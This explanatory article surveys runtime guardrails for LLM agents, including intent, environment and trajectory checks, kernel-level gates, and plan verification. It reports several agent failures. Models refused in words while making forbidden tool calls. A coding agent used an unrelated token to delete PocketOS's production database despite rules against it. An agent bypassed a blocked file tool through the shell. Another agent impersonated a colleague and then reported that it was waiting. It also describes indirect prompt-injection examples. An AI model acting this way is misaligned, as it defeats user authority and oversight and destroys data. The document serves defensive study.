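# Layered runtime guardrails for LLM agents: checking intent, environment and trajectory, and stopping or undoing actions

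## What a runtime guardrail for an agent does

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools or controlling a machine. A runtime guardrail is software outside the model that checks the agent's proposed actions while the agent runs and can block or change them. Organisations already use agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service. A wrong action can wipe a database, pay the wrong person or, if the agent controls a robot, injure someone.

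An agent works in a loop. The model receives a person's instruction and a list of the tools it may use. It writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function such as sending an email or deleting a file. Ordinary software runs that function and adds the result (the observation) to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to write its next step, and the loop repeats until it returns a final answer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Some agents first write out a plan, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state of the world just before it.

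An agent's model can affect a database or a motor only by writing text in a fixed format, which another program then acts on. A guardrail runs after the model proposes an action and before the action takes effect.

### Why filtering text does not control actions

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also filter what the models write. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether that training carries over to tool use. If it did, a model that refused a request in text would also not make the corresponding tool call, and a guardrail on actions would rarely be needed.

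In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave mock tools to six models that were current in February 2026, asked them to do things forbidden by the rules of six regulated fields, and scored their text and tool calls separately. In one pharmaceutical case, the model answered that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told models to verify authorisation before every call, a refusal in text still accompanied a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message of each run, so in some cases the model may have made the call before refusing, which would be less strange but would not undo the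 call.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller open-weight models matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The tool versions named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

The low end of that range makes Command R 7B look safer than it is. The model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern in larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under a neutral prompt, mostly by calling no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time.

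Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in their models' internal activations. They found a direction associated with refusal, which weakened in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the model then made no call at all. Adjusting refusal inside the model is therefore an imprecise way to control its tool use.

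A guardrail acts after the model has proposed an action. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on software that blocked forbidden calls and stripped personal data from tool results, the models kept attempting forbidden calls at about the same rate, though the experiment could have missed a drop smaller than roughly ten percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, however, leaks of personal data into the replies fell for all six models, by between 6 and 31 points. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety training), proposed to "let the access controls handle" the question of permission, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. The guardrail blocked the reads, which would otherwise have gone through.

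### The gate and its verdicts

An action must pass through the gate before it takes effect. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) models the gate as a function that takes the effects the agent has produced so far, the action it proposes and any scores from a learned judge, and returns a verdict. The gate can allow the action, block it, replace it with another (such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it), or hold it and ask a person.

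A policy is a rule that the gate applies. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list, never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap, and send nothing more once the user revokes access. To enforce the cap, the gate has to keep a record of earlier transfers, because each one may be under the cap on its own. To enforce revocation, it has to track whether the user has revoked access. The email rule is harder to enforce because it requires judging whether text contains personal data, and any method of judging that will sometimes be wrong. A breach of any of these policies happens at an identifiable step, and the gate's job is to refuse that step.

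A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is allowing an action that violates the policy, and a false block is blocking one that complies. As rates they are conditional probabilities:

- miss rate = P(allow | the action violates the policy)
- false-block rate = P(block | the action complies)

Miss and false-block rates are useful mainly when read together, because a gate can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false blocks by allowing everything. Ray calls a gate sound if no sequence of actions it allows ever breaks the policy, and transparent if it leaves every compliant sequence unchanged. False blocks add up over a long task. At a false-block rate of 1%, an agent that makes 300 compliant calls will be interrupted needlessly about three times. Violating calls may be far rarer, but one miss can be enough to lose a database. Both rates are relative to the policy as written, so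 allowing a harmful action does not count as a miss if nobody thought to forbid it.

Gates of this sort are older than language models. In computer security, Fred Schneider set out a theory in 2000 of execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended the idea with edit automata, which can also suppress or insert actions. Control engineers developed a similar mechanism in the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, a complicated, high-performance controller runs the machine until it gets close to a state from which a simple, well-verified controller could not recover it. A switch then gives control to the simple one. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues used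 shields in 2018, which are components built from a formal safety specification that correct a learner's unsafe choices. Ray treats the agent gate as a descendant of shields and names four things that make the approach harder to apply to agents: the judge of a policy may be fallible, the effects of an action may be irreversible, actions carry an unlimited variety of data, and text that the agent reads, such as a hostile email, can steer what it proposes next.

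### Three questions about an action

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) divide the safety of an agent's actions into three parts, each with its own check. An intent check tests whether the plan or action serves the authorised user's goal and obeys policy. An environment check tests whether the action is permitted in the current state of the world. A trajectory check tests whether the current or predicted sequence of states stays safe. Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no safe design can have fewer than three separate stages, but the distinction is useful whether or not that is right.

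Their worked example is an imaginary service robot in an elderly care home. It has wheels, a flexible arm, depth cameras and a laser scanner, and it works on two floors with a moderate number of people around. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that each resident is well and has had enough to drink, bring water where needed, and disturb nobody during rest periods. The language model turns this into a plan of visits, assessments and deliveries.

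The intent check happens before the robot looks at anything. It confirms that the caregiver has the authority to give the order, then compares the plan with the order and the rules. A plan that leaves out the water fails because it does less than the caregiver asked. A plan also fails if it schedules a visit during rest hours without an override, or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The intent check also passes limits on speed, force and forbidden areas to the later checks.

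A plan can pass all of that and still be wrong for the conditions that afternoon. The environment check compares the current state of the building with the robot's operational design domain, the set of conditions under which it is certified to operate. A clinical procedure is in progress in Room 15, so the check blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit, but the robot is certified to operate in that light below a set speed, so the visit goes ahead with a speed limit.

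The trajectory check takes over once the robot is moving. When a resident steps into the corridor and comes closer than the minimum distance, the robot holds its position. In Room 12, the check limits the arm's force while the resident takes the glass, adjusting as the resident moves. In Room 18, someone has rearranged the furniture and the robot can't reach the delivery point. Correcting the arm or wheels won't solve that, so the check sends an updated obstacle map to the earlier stages, and the system may have to draw up a new plan.

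### The PocketOS deletion

The robot is hypothetical, but on Friday 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database, a real coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

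By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so it needed an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over his whole Railway account. The agent sent a single request from the command line. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the volume, which held the production data, was deleted in nine seconds.

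Deleting the volume also deleted the backups PocketOS kept on it, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then restored the data, which Crane told ABC News took less than 30 minutes once the company's chief executive stepped in (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen.

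Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. Abdelwahab listed no ordinary token limited by type of operation, such as one that can edit domains but not delete anything, so Crane's complaint is still partly valid. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

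Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, since the model wrote it afterwards and on request. The command is stronger evidence, and Crane and Railway both quote it.

An intent check would have compared that command with the assigned task. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent was using a key that Crane had made for something else. That alone is reason to block the request or ask a person. An environment check would have looked up which services depend on the volume, whether production is among them, and whether a copy exists elsewhere. A trajectory check would have predicted the effects of the deletion, including the loss of the backups. It might also have reacted sooner, when the agent responded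 to a failed login by searching unrelated files for a key. The checks are harder to separate here than in the robot example, because the same line in Railway's documentation is enough to establish both where the backups are stored, which is a fact about the present, and that they would be lost, which is a prediction.

A narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion without any agent-specific guardrail, because Railway would have refused the request. PocketOS did have other protections. Its project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked, and Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but the agent called an older programming interface, which deleted immediately until Railway changed it that week. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are advisory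 and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that carries out destructive operations. The way the agent sent the command supports this. It could open a command line and send any web request, so a gate that inspected only its named tools could have missed the deletion.

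## Placing the checks: why three stages and one gate

A designer has to decide when each check runs and where in the software the gate sits. Bensalem and colleagues claim that an adequate design needs at least three stages, for intent, environment and trajectory, and that an assessor must be able to certify each one separately. They ran no experiments, so the claim depends on their argument. Experiments on the gate's location show that a gate at the tool call misses many actions.

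### The argument for three stages

The information available to a check grows as the agent works. Before the agent observes anything, a check has the user's request, the policies and the user's role. After an observation it also has an estimate of the state of the world, which it can compare with the operational design domain. During execution it also has the actual sequence of states and control commands. Bensalem and colleagues call these information sets I_U, I_O and I_F, after their names for the three layers (user, operational and functional). Each set contains the one before it and adds something new:

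I_U ⊂ I_O ⊂ I_F

The proof that the additions matter uses pairs of runs. Suppose the care-home robot receives the same order and makes the same plan on two days, but on one of them a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15. A check that has only I_U gets the same inputs both times, so it returns the same verdict, which is wrong on one of the days. Two runs can also share a plan and a state of the world and still differ in whether the robot hits someone, because neither the model nor the motors are fully predictable. A check limited to I_O can't tell those runs apart. The proof assumes only that the world is sometimes outside the permitted conditions and that a run sometimes goes wrong even inside them.

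Bensalem and colleagues then set three requirements:

- D1: a check must settle whether the plan has authorisation before execution begins, using only information available before any observation of the world.
- D2: whether the environment permits the plan depends on the actual state of the world, so a check can settle this only after observing that state.
- D3: whether the motion stays safe depends on a trajectory that does not exist until the machine is running, so a check must settle this during execution.

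Their reason for D1 is that physical actions are often irreversible, so correcting an unauthorised plan afterwards may not undo its effects. For D2 and D3, they consider two shortcuts. A check could rely on a state of the world assumed in advance or on a simulated trajectory, but it would be only as good as the assumption or simulation. It could instead be designed for the worst case, but it would then block nearly everything useful.

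From these requirements they argue that two stages can't be enough, by going through each way of merging two of the three.

Suppose a designer merges the intent and environment checks. If the combined check runs before the agent observes the world, it must rely on a guess about the world's state, which breaks D2. If it runs after the observation, it breaks D1, because an unauthorised plan may have started before the check finishes.

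Merging the environment and trajectory checks causes a different problem. The controller that steers the robot relies on a fixed verdict that the building is within the permitted conditions. In a merged check, that verdict would depend on trajectory data that change at every control step, so the controller could no longer rely on it.

The remaining option is to merge the intent and trajectory checks and keep the environment check separate. The intent check has to finish before any observation, and the trajectory check can't begin until the robot is moving. The merged component therefore runs them one after the other, which Bensalem and colleagues count as two stages. They conclude that every two-stage design either breaks a requirement or actually contains three stages. Designers may add more stages, for instance by splitting the intent check into separate checks on the user's wishes, regulations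 and ethics.

### What each layer contains

In this architecture each layer has four parts. A monitor observes the request, the world or the motion. A guardrail enforces the layer's limits. A fallback takes over when the guardrail can't find a safe way to continue. The fourth part is an assume-guarantee contract, a statement that the layer delivers some property with some probability if its inputs satisfy an assumption.

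The contracts form a chain. The intent layer assumes that the request comes from an authorised user, and guarantees a plan that visits only authorised rooms and breaks no policy. The environment layer assumes such a plan, and guarantees that execution stays within the operational design domain. The trajectory layer assumes execution within that domain, and guarantees that the robot collides with nobody, keeps its contact force under a limit, and corrects itself or stops if something goes wrong. If the building is outside the certified conditions, the trajectory layer's guarantee no longer applies, however good the controller is.

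The limits that the layers pass down are of two kinds. Caps are numerical, such as a maximum speed or force, and zones are places, times or tasks that are off limits. The system combines them by taking the lowest cap and every zone:

- final cap = min(cap_U, cap_O, cap_F)
- final zones = zones_U ∪ zones_O ∪ zones_F

No layer can loosen a limit that another has set. Suppose the intent layer limits the robot to 0.8 metres per second near residents, and the environment layer limits it to 0.4 in the dim corridor to Room 12. The robot must then keep to 0.4 in that corridor. If the intent layer rules out the bathroom and the environment layer rules out Room 15, the robot may enter neither. The drawback is that the strictest limit always applies, and Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking every action.

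Status signals travel the other way. The trajectory layer reports that operation is normal, that it has overridden a command, or that it has entered a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state planned in advance. The environment layer reports normal, degraded or minimal risk. Only the user is above the intent layer, so its outputs are approval, a request for clarification, or denial. In Room 18, the obstacle report goes first to the environment layer, which can issue new limits. If the plan still can't go ahead, the signal reaches the intent layer, which has the plan recomputed or notifies the caregiver.

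Running three layers in sequence takes time, so Bensalem and colleagues restrict the design to agents that plan over longer periods than the checks take. They leave a full study of the delay to future work.

### How far the argument holds

Requirements D1, D2 and D3 each assign a question to a different moment, so they already contain most of the conclusion that there are three moments.

D1 is the most doubtful of them. Irreversibility is a reason to authorise a plan before the first action that matters, but D1 requires authorisation before the first observation. A merged check could read the state of the world and judge intent and environment together before letting the agent act. That would prevent the harm that motivates D1. The merged check fails in the collapse argument only because D1 rules it out by definition.

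D1 has some merit, because looking is sometimes itself an action. A robot that drives into a bathroom with its cameras on has already invaded someone's privacy. In one run of Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the forbidden action was reading passwords and keys. An agent therefore needs authority before making each sensitive observation, but a check doesn't have to settle the authority for the whole plan before the agent reads anything.

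Software agents usually read data before they act. A customer-service agent, for example, looks up an order before deciding what to do about it. If the shop allows refunds only for delivered orders, checking whether the agent may issue one requires the order's status from the database as well as the request, the policy and the user's role.

In Bensalem and colleagues' framework, the intent layer guarantees that the plan encodes conditional actions correctly, so it could approve "refund the order if it has been delivered" and leave the environment layer to check the condition. Their operational design domain already includes rules about authorisation. This would work for an agent that writes its conditions in advance, though compliance with policy would be split between two layers. It suits an agent less well if it chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. Even the robot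 departs from the strict order after Room 18, because its revised plan reflects what it has already seen.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, built a system that merges the two checks. The model proposes a structured action, i, with a written justification, J. Before anything runs, a separate control program evaluates

E = E_policy(i, s, P) ∧ E_consistency(i, J, ŝ)

where s is the true state of the system, P is the set of policies, and ŝ is the version of the state that the model saw, with identifying details removed. Both parts must pass. The refund rule fits directly into E_policy, with the order's delivery status as part of s. In a prototype for managing cloud infrastructure, the policy part blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency part rejected the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. He and Yu used their own benchmark, so the result shows that a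 merged check is practical, without showing how it would do against unfamiliar failures. The system also has no equivalent of the robot's continuous trajectory check.

Bensalem and colleagues anticipate the objection that one component could check intent and then environment. They reply that such a component would contain the same layers internally and still leave the trajectory unchecked. They also argue that D1 to D3 follow from physical causality, since no check can use data that do not yet exist. This argument supports D2 and D3 well, but it supports D1 less because D1 forbids a check from using data that do exist.

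The claim that a successful component has rebuilt the layers makes the necessity argument almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample then counts as a three-layer system. The part of their reply about auditing is stronger. If one component returns a single yes or no, an outsider can't measure how often it misjudges intent and how often it misjudges the environment, and their formula for overall safety requires both rates. This is a good reason to record separate verdicts, even when the same program computes them from the same data.

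D3 also means something different for software. A robot's arm can be corrected while it moves, but the request that deleted PocketOS's volume was a single step that couldn't be corrected partway through. A check could only have predicted its effects, which is an inferior substitute under D3. So for software agents, the trajectory check mostly applies to a series of calls.

Tallam (2026) also argues for a minimum set of components in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, but arrives at five. One reasoning plane judges each action, and four others enforce the judgement through the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on, and the data stores. Tallam argues that removing any of the five would leave some class of threat uncovered, and that a sixth would be redundant. Bensalem and colleagues divide safety by when information arrives,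 whereas Tallam divides it mainly by where enforcement happens, so each minimum depends on how the problem is divided.

The two designs also differ in how they reach a decision. Tallam wants a single judgement with access to the plan, the session's history and the whole chain of people and agents that delegated authority. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a confidential document and to email outsiders. Separate checks could approve both steps and so let the agent leak the document. Nested information sets avoid part of this problem, because each later check can use everything available to the earlier ones, but the designer also has to keep a history of the session. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but did not run the full architecture against a live agent benchmark.

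### Dividing guardrails by the object they inspect

An older approach appears in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 32 studies and sorts guardrails along three dimensions. The first is the quality the guardrail protects, such as privacy, security or fairness. The second is the stage of the pipeline: the prompt, the intermediate results or the final result. The third is the artefact inspected, which may be a goal, a plan, a tool, the agent's memory, a knowledge base or another agent.

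They also list thirteen things a guardrail can do and match them to these targets. For example, a guardrail on a plan can block, flag, modify or validate it, or send it to a person, and a guardrail on a tool can block, retry or defer the call. They offer the matches as illustrations and did not test the architecture in operation.

The name comes from a model of accidents in which each layer of defence is a slice of cheese with holes. A hazard gets through only if the holes line up, so a weakness in one layer matters less when another covers it. Shamsujjoha and colleagues expect the holes to be in different places. That is less likely if the same language model judges in several layers, because those layers could share a blind spot.

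Bensalem and colleagues argue that the layers have different jobs and can't replace one another. A perfect intent check won't reveal that Room 15 is in use. They object that sorting guardrails by artefact doesn't show whether each check had the right information when it ran. In the refund case, a designer following the taxonomy might put guardrails on the prompt, the plan and the refund tool and still never look up whether the order arrived. The taxonomy is more useful as an inventory of what needs protection, because it covers things that the three-stage scheme leaves in the background, such as poisoned memory and messages from other agents. A designer can then use the information sets to decide when each check can run.

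### Where the gate sits

Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's loop where software can intervene: forming a plan, retrieving context, selecting a tool, generating its arguments, committing the action, returning the output, and recording what happened. Committing the action is the last point where a gate can stop it without having to compensate for its effects. Earlier checks can save work by rejecting a bad plan, but the gate still has to control the commit.

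It also has to cover every route to that step. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general principle of complete mediation, under which a secure system checks every access to every object. In their design, He and Yu explicitly assume that all changes to the system pass through one controlled operation. Their safety guarantee does not cover changes an agent makes any other way.

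Coding agents can often act through the shell, or command line, instead, as at PocketOS. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares three command-line coding agents and finds that they attach path checks to individual tools, so shell commands can bypass the checks. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs with a real model. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

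Inspecting the text of shell commands closes only part of this gap, because a command can start a program whose contents the gate never examines. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool called validate_patch, which checks a proposed code change as advertised but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its output look harmless, so a gate that examines only tool calls would miss the deletion.

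The operating system does have that sign, because programs can't open files, start other programs or use the network without making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *ClawLess* (2026) points out that this applies to agents as much as to other software, which makes system calls a natural place for a gate. But system calls are much lower-level than policies. The kernel receives a request to write certain bytes to a file, whereas a policy may require developers to run the tests before committing code.

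### Enforcement in the operating system

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to bridge that gap. They first collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents, and found 1,361 policy statements. Of these, 17% concerned reasoning or communication, which leave no trace in the system, and 38% concerned the contents of files. A kernel gate could enforce the remaining 45%: 29% needed only a single event, such as a command or a network connection, and 16% depended on the order of events or the flow of data.

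ActPlane is their gate for that last group. A person or an agent writes rules in a small language, and a compiler turns them into tables for a program inside the Linux kernel. One rule blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the source code last changed. To enforce such rules, ActPlane tracks what has happened and attaches labels to processes, files and network connections. If a process reads a file of secret keys, it gets a label, and anything it writes or starts inherits that label. A rule can then stop labelled data from reaching the network, whichever program tries to send it.

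In ActPlane, the agent's process and everything it starts belong to a policy domain. An agent can add rules to its own domain, but it can't remove or weaken those that ActPlane loaded before the agent started. ActPlane relies on agents to translate vague project rules into exact commands, so a manipulated agent could write itself useless rules. The earlier rules would still apply.

ActPlane can respond to a violation by blocking the operation before it happens, killing the process afterwards, or only notifying the agent. Killing the process may be too late if a single system call does the damage. Joos and Pradel saw this with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that watches events and then reacts. In the validate_patch case, it correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. Rules for irreversible actions therefore need to block the operation.

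Zheng and colleagues compared locations for the gate by generating five action sequences for each of 38 project rules, two that complied and three that broke the rule. One violation was a direct tool call, one went through a script, and one was hidden behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three defences at the tool call (a language model, a pattern matcher and a data-flow tracker) detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call defences caught almost none of the indirect ones. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the gap doesn't show how often agents break rules indirectly in practice.

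A system succeeds on Zheng and colleagues' main score when the agent returns to compliance after a violation, or when a compliant run finishes without wrongful interference. ActPlane scored 75.8%, against 45% to 49% for the tool-call defences. But a version that gave the agent no explanation scored only 53.7%, although it detected nearly as many violations. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, so the detection rates are better evidence than this score about where to put the gate.

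In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane prevented 78 of those cases, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, so wider coverage did not eliminate false blocks. ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%, depending on the workload and the number of rules.

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer also works at the system call, but it asks a language model to judge any call that its fixed rules and earlier decisions don't settle. The model receives the task, the tool call and the agent's reason for making it. Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. It added an average of 47 seconds per task, which is tolerable for a long coding job but not for a robot's control loop.

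A kernel gate has blind spots of its own. The 28 unsafe cases that ActPlane missed involved harmful chat messages, unsafe text inside files, and changes inside separate services, such as a database. The two locations compare as follows:

| What the agent does | Gate at the tool call | Gate in the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a forbidden command directly | Visible | Visible |
| Runs a script that contains the command | May show only the script's name | Visible |
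| Calls a tool that secretly deletes a file | Shows only the advertised call | Visible |
| Sends a web request that deletes data at another company | Visible if the command spells it out | Shows the connection but not the deletion |
| Sends a harmful chat message | Visible if a tool sends it | Hidden |

The PocketOS deletion belongs in the fourth row. It happened on Railway's servers, so a kernel gate on the agent's machine could have blocked the connection but could not have detected the volume's deletion. Blocking every connection to Railway would also have stopped legitimate work. AgentBouncer sends web traffic through a proxy, a program that can examine each request before passing it on. One gate may therefore need to intercept actions at several points, applying the same decision at each.

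Some controls belong outside the agent's machine. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that runtime filtering usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad, poorly limited access to tools, and that some protection has to come from the architecture, network isolation or the way people work. Crane proposes one such control, which would enforce limits in the code that carries out destructive operations and would cover named tools, scripts and command lines.

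## Checking the goal and the plan before execution

To check intent, the gate needs the user's request in a form that a program can compare with an action, but ordinary requests are rarely that precise. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up a disk without defining "clean" or naming the files it must leave alone.

### From a request to an intent record

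An intent record states who made the request, what outcome they want, which targets the agent may act on, which conditions must hold and which effects the agent must not cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write most of this as a task specification:

S = (G, I, A, B)

G tests whether the final state is the one the user wanted. I is the set of conditions that must stay true, A is the set of authorised actions, and B is the resource budget. A run complies if G holds at the end, every action belongs to A, and the conditions in I held wherever they applied. The specification leaves out the requester's identity. A gate needs this too, because an order that is proper from a caregiver may be improper from a visitor.

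One of their cases shows why A has to be narrower than the agent's access rights. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own company chat account "Alex Turner", which the software allowed because the agent was logged in as an administrator. It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The task gave the agent no reason to edit the user directory, so a check against A would have blocked the renaming.

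### Four ways an action can go wrong

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails and send the summary to Alice.

The request may be harmful, for instance if the emails hold patient records that Alice has no right to see. The agent may misread the request and write to the wrong Alice. It may do more than the user asked, such as deleting the emails to tidy up after sending the summary. One of the emails may contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the agent may obey it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this last failure indirect prompt injection.

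Prompt injection is hard to rule out because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds. In the main example in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The list tells the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails says to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The to-do list and the forwarding instruction both arrive as email text, but the user authorised only the to-do list.

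### Limiting the agent to what the task needs

In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and the available tools, then writes rules that allow or forbid calling a tool with particular arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is "alice". Ordinary code checks each tool call against the rules, applies prohibitions first, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

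The first policy in the example allows only a search for the to-do email. Once the agent has read the list, it needs more permissions, and so would an attacker. Progent therefore treats updates that add permissions differently from updates that only remove them. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If it might, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy, P′. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then tests whether

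A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. If the test succeeds, P′ takes effect immediately. If P′ would allow even one call that P did not, the update needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient goes through automatically, while adding permission to send email does not.

When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent or ask the user. By default it returns an explanation and tells the agent to continue with the original task.

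Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with hostile text planted in the tool results. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. Progent did better overall than six other defences, including three detectors of injected text and a filter that removed whole tools. The filter ignored the arguments in tool calls, so it had to allow every email or none. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

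These headline results came from the policies that the model wrote, not from the approval step, because every expansion in the experiment was approved automatically, as a careless user might do. Even a policy written from the request alone and never updated reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but the approver can still wrongly accept the change. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions, so a reviewer would have few to read, but any expansion induced by an attacker would be among them. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions, such as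 text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

### Verifying a plan before any tool runs

A list of permitted tool calls is a poor way to express rules about the order of calls. For example, an airline may require its agent, before cancelling a booking, to confirm that the customer has not flown any part of it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules against the whole plan before the agent makes its first tool call.

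Soteria starts from a company's policy document and the definitions of its tools. A language model drafts logical formulas from them and a person corrects the drafts, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. The cancellation rule becomes

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation must come after a check on the same reservation, and that check must have found that no flight had been flown.

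When a customer asks to cancel a reservation, a model writes a plan as a graph whose branches depend on the results of tool calls. One such plan looks up the booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, then checks every path through the plan for whether each tool call has valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether the path satisfies the formulas. This plan fails because it never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown.

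Soteria returns the error to the model, which gets a fixed number of retries (eight in the main experiment). If no plan passes completely, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one. During the run, a monitor also checks each call against the formulas and blocks violations. The agent can then consult the plan for another way forward. It may normally depart from the plan as long as it obeys the formulas, but a strict mode blocks every call that the plan does not permit at that point.

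He and colleagues ran 207 airline, retail and general tool-use tasks on four models. They compared Soteria with the same models under no guardrail, under a language model that judged each action, and under two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A run succeeded only if it completed the task without breaking a formula. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| Tasks | Soteria | Best alternative |
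|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Retail | 90.4% | 46.5% |
| General tool use | 18.6% | 11.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model. This result was nearly guaranteed, because its monitor enforced the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected some formulas while auditing the results. On the general tasks, the unprotected Opus completed 30.2% if violations are ignored, so agents finished fewer tasks with Soteria.

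Verifying the plan contributed less than the overall results suggest. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unverified plan and broke the formulas 13 times. Verification raised success to 46% and reduced violations to 10. Reusing sub-plans that had already passed verification raised success to 50%, with 12 violations. Violations fell to zero only when He and colleagues added the run-time monitor, and success rose to 60%. A verified plan can't prevent many violations if the agent doesn't have to follow it. In five repeated runs with three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, too close to say with confidence which is better.

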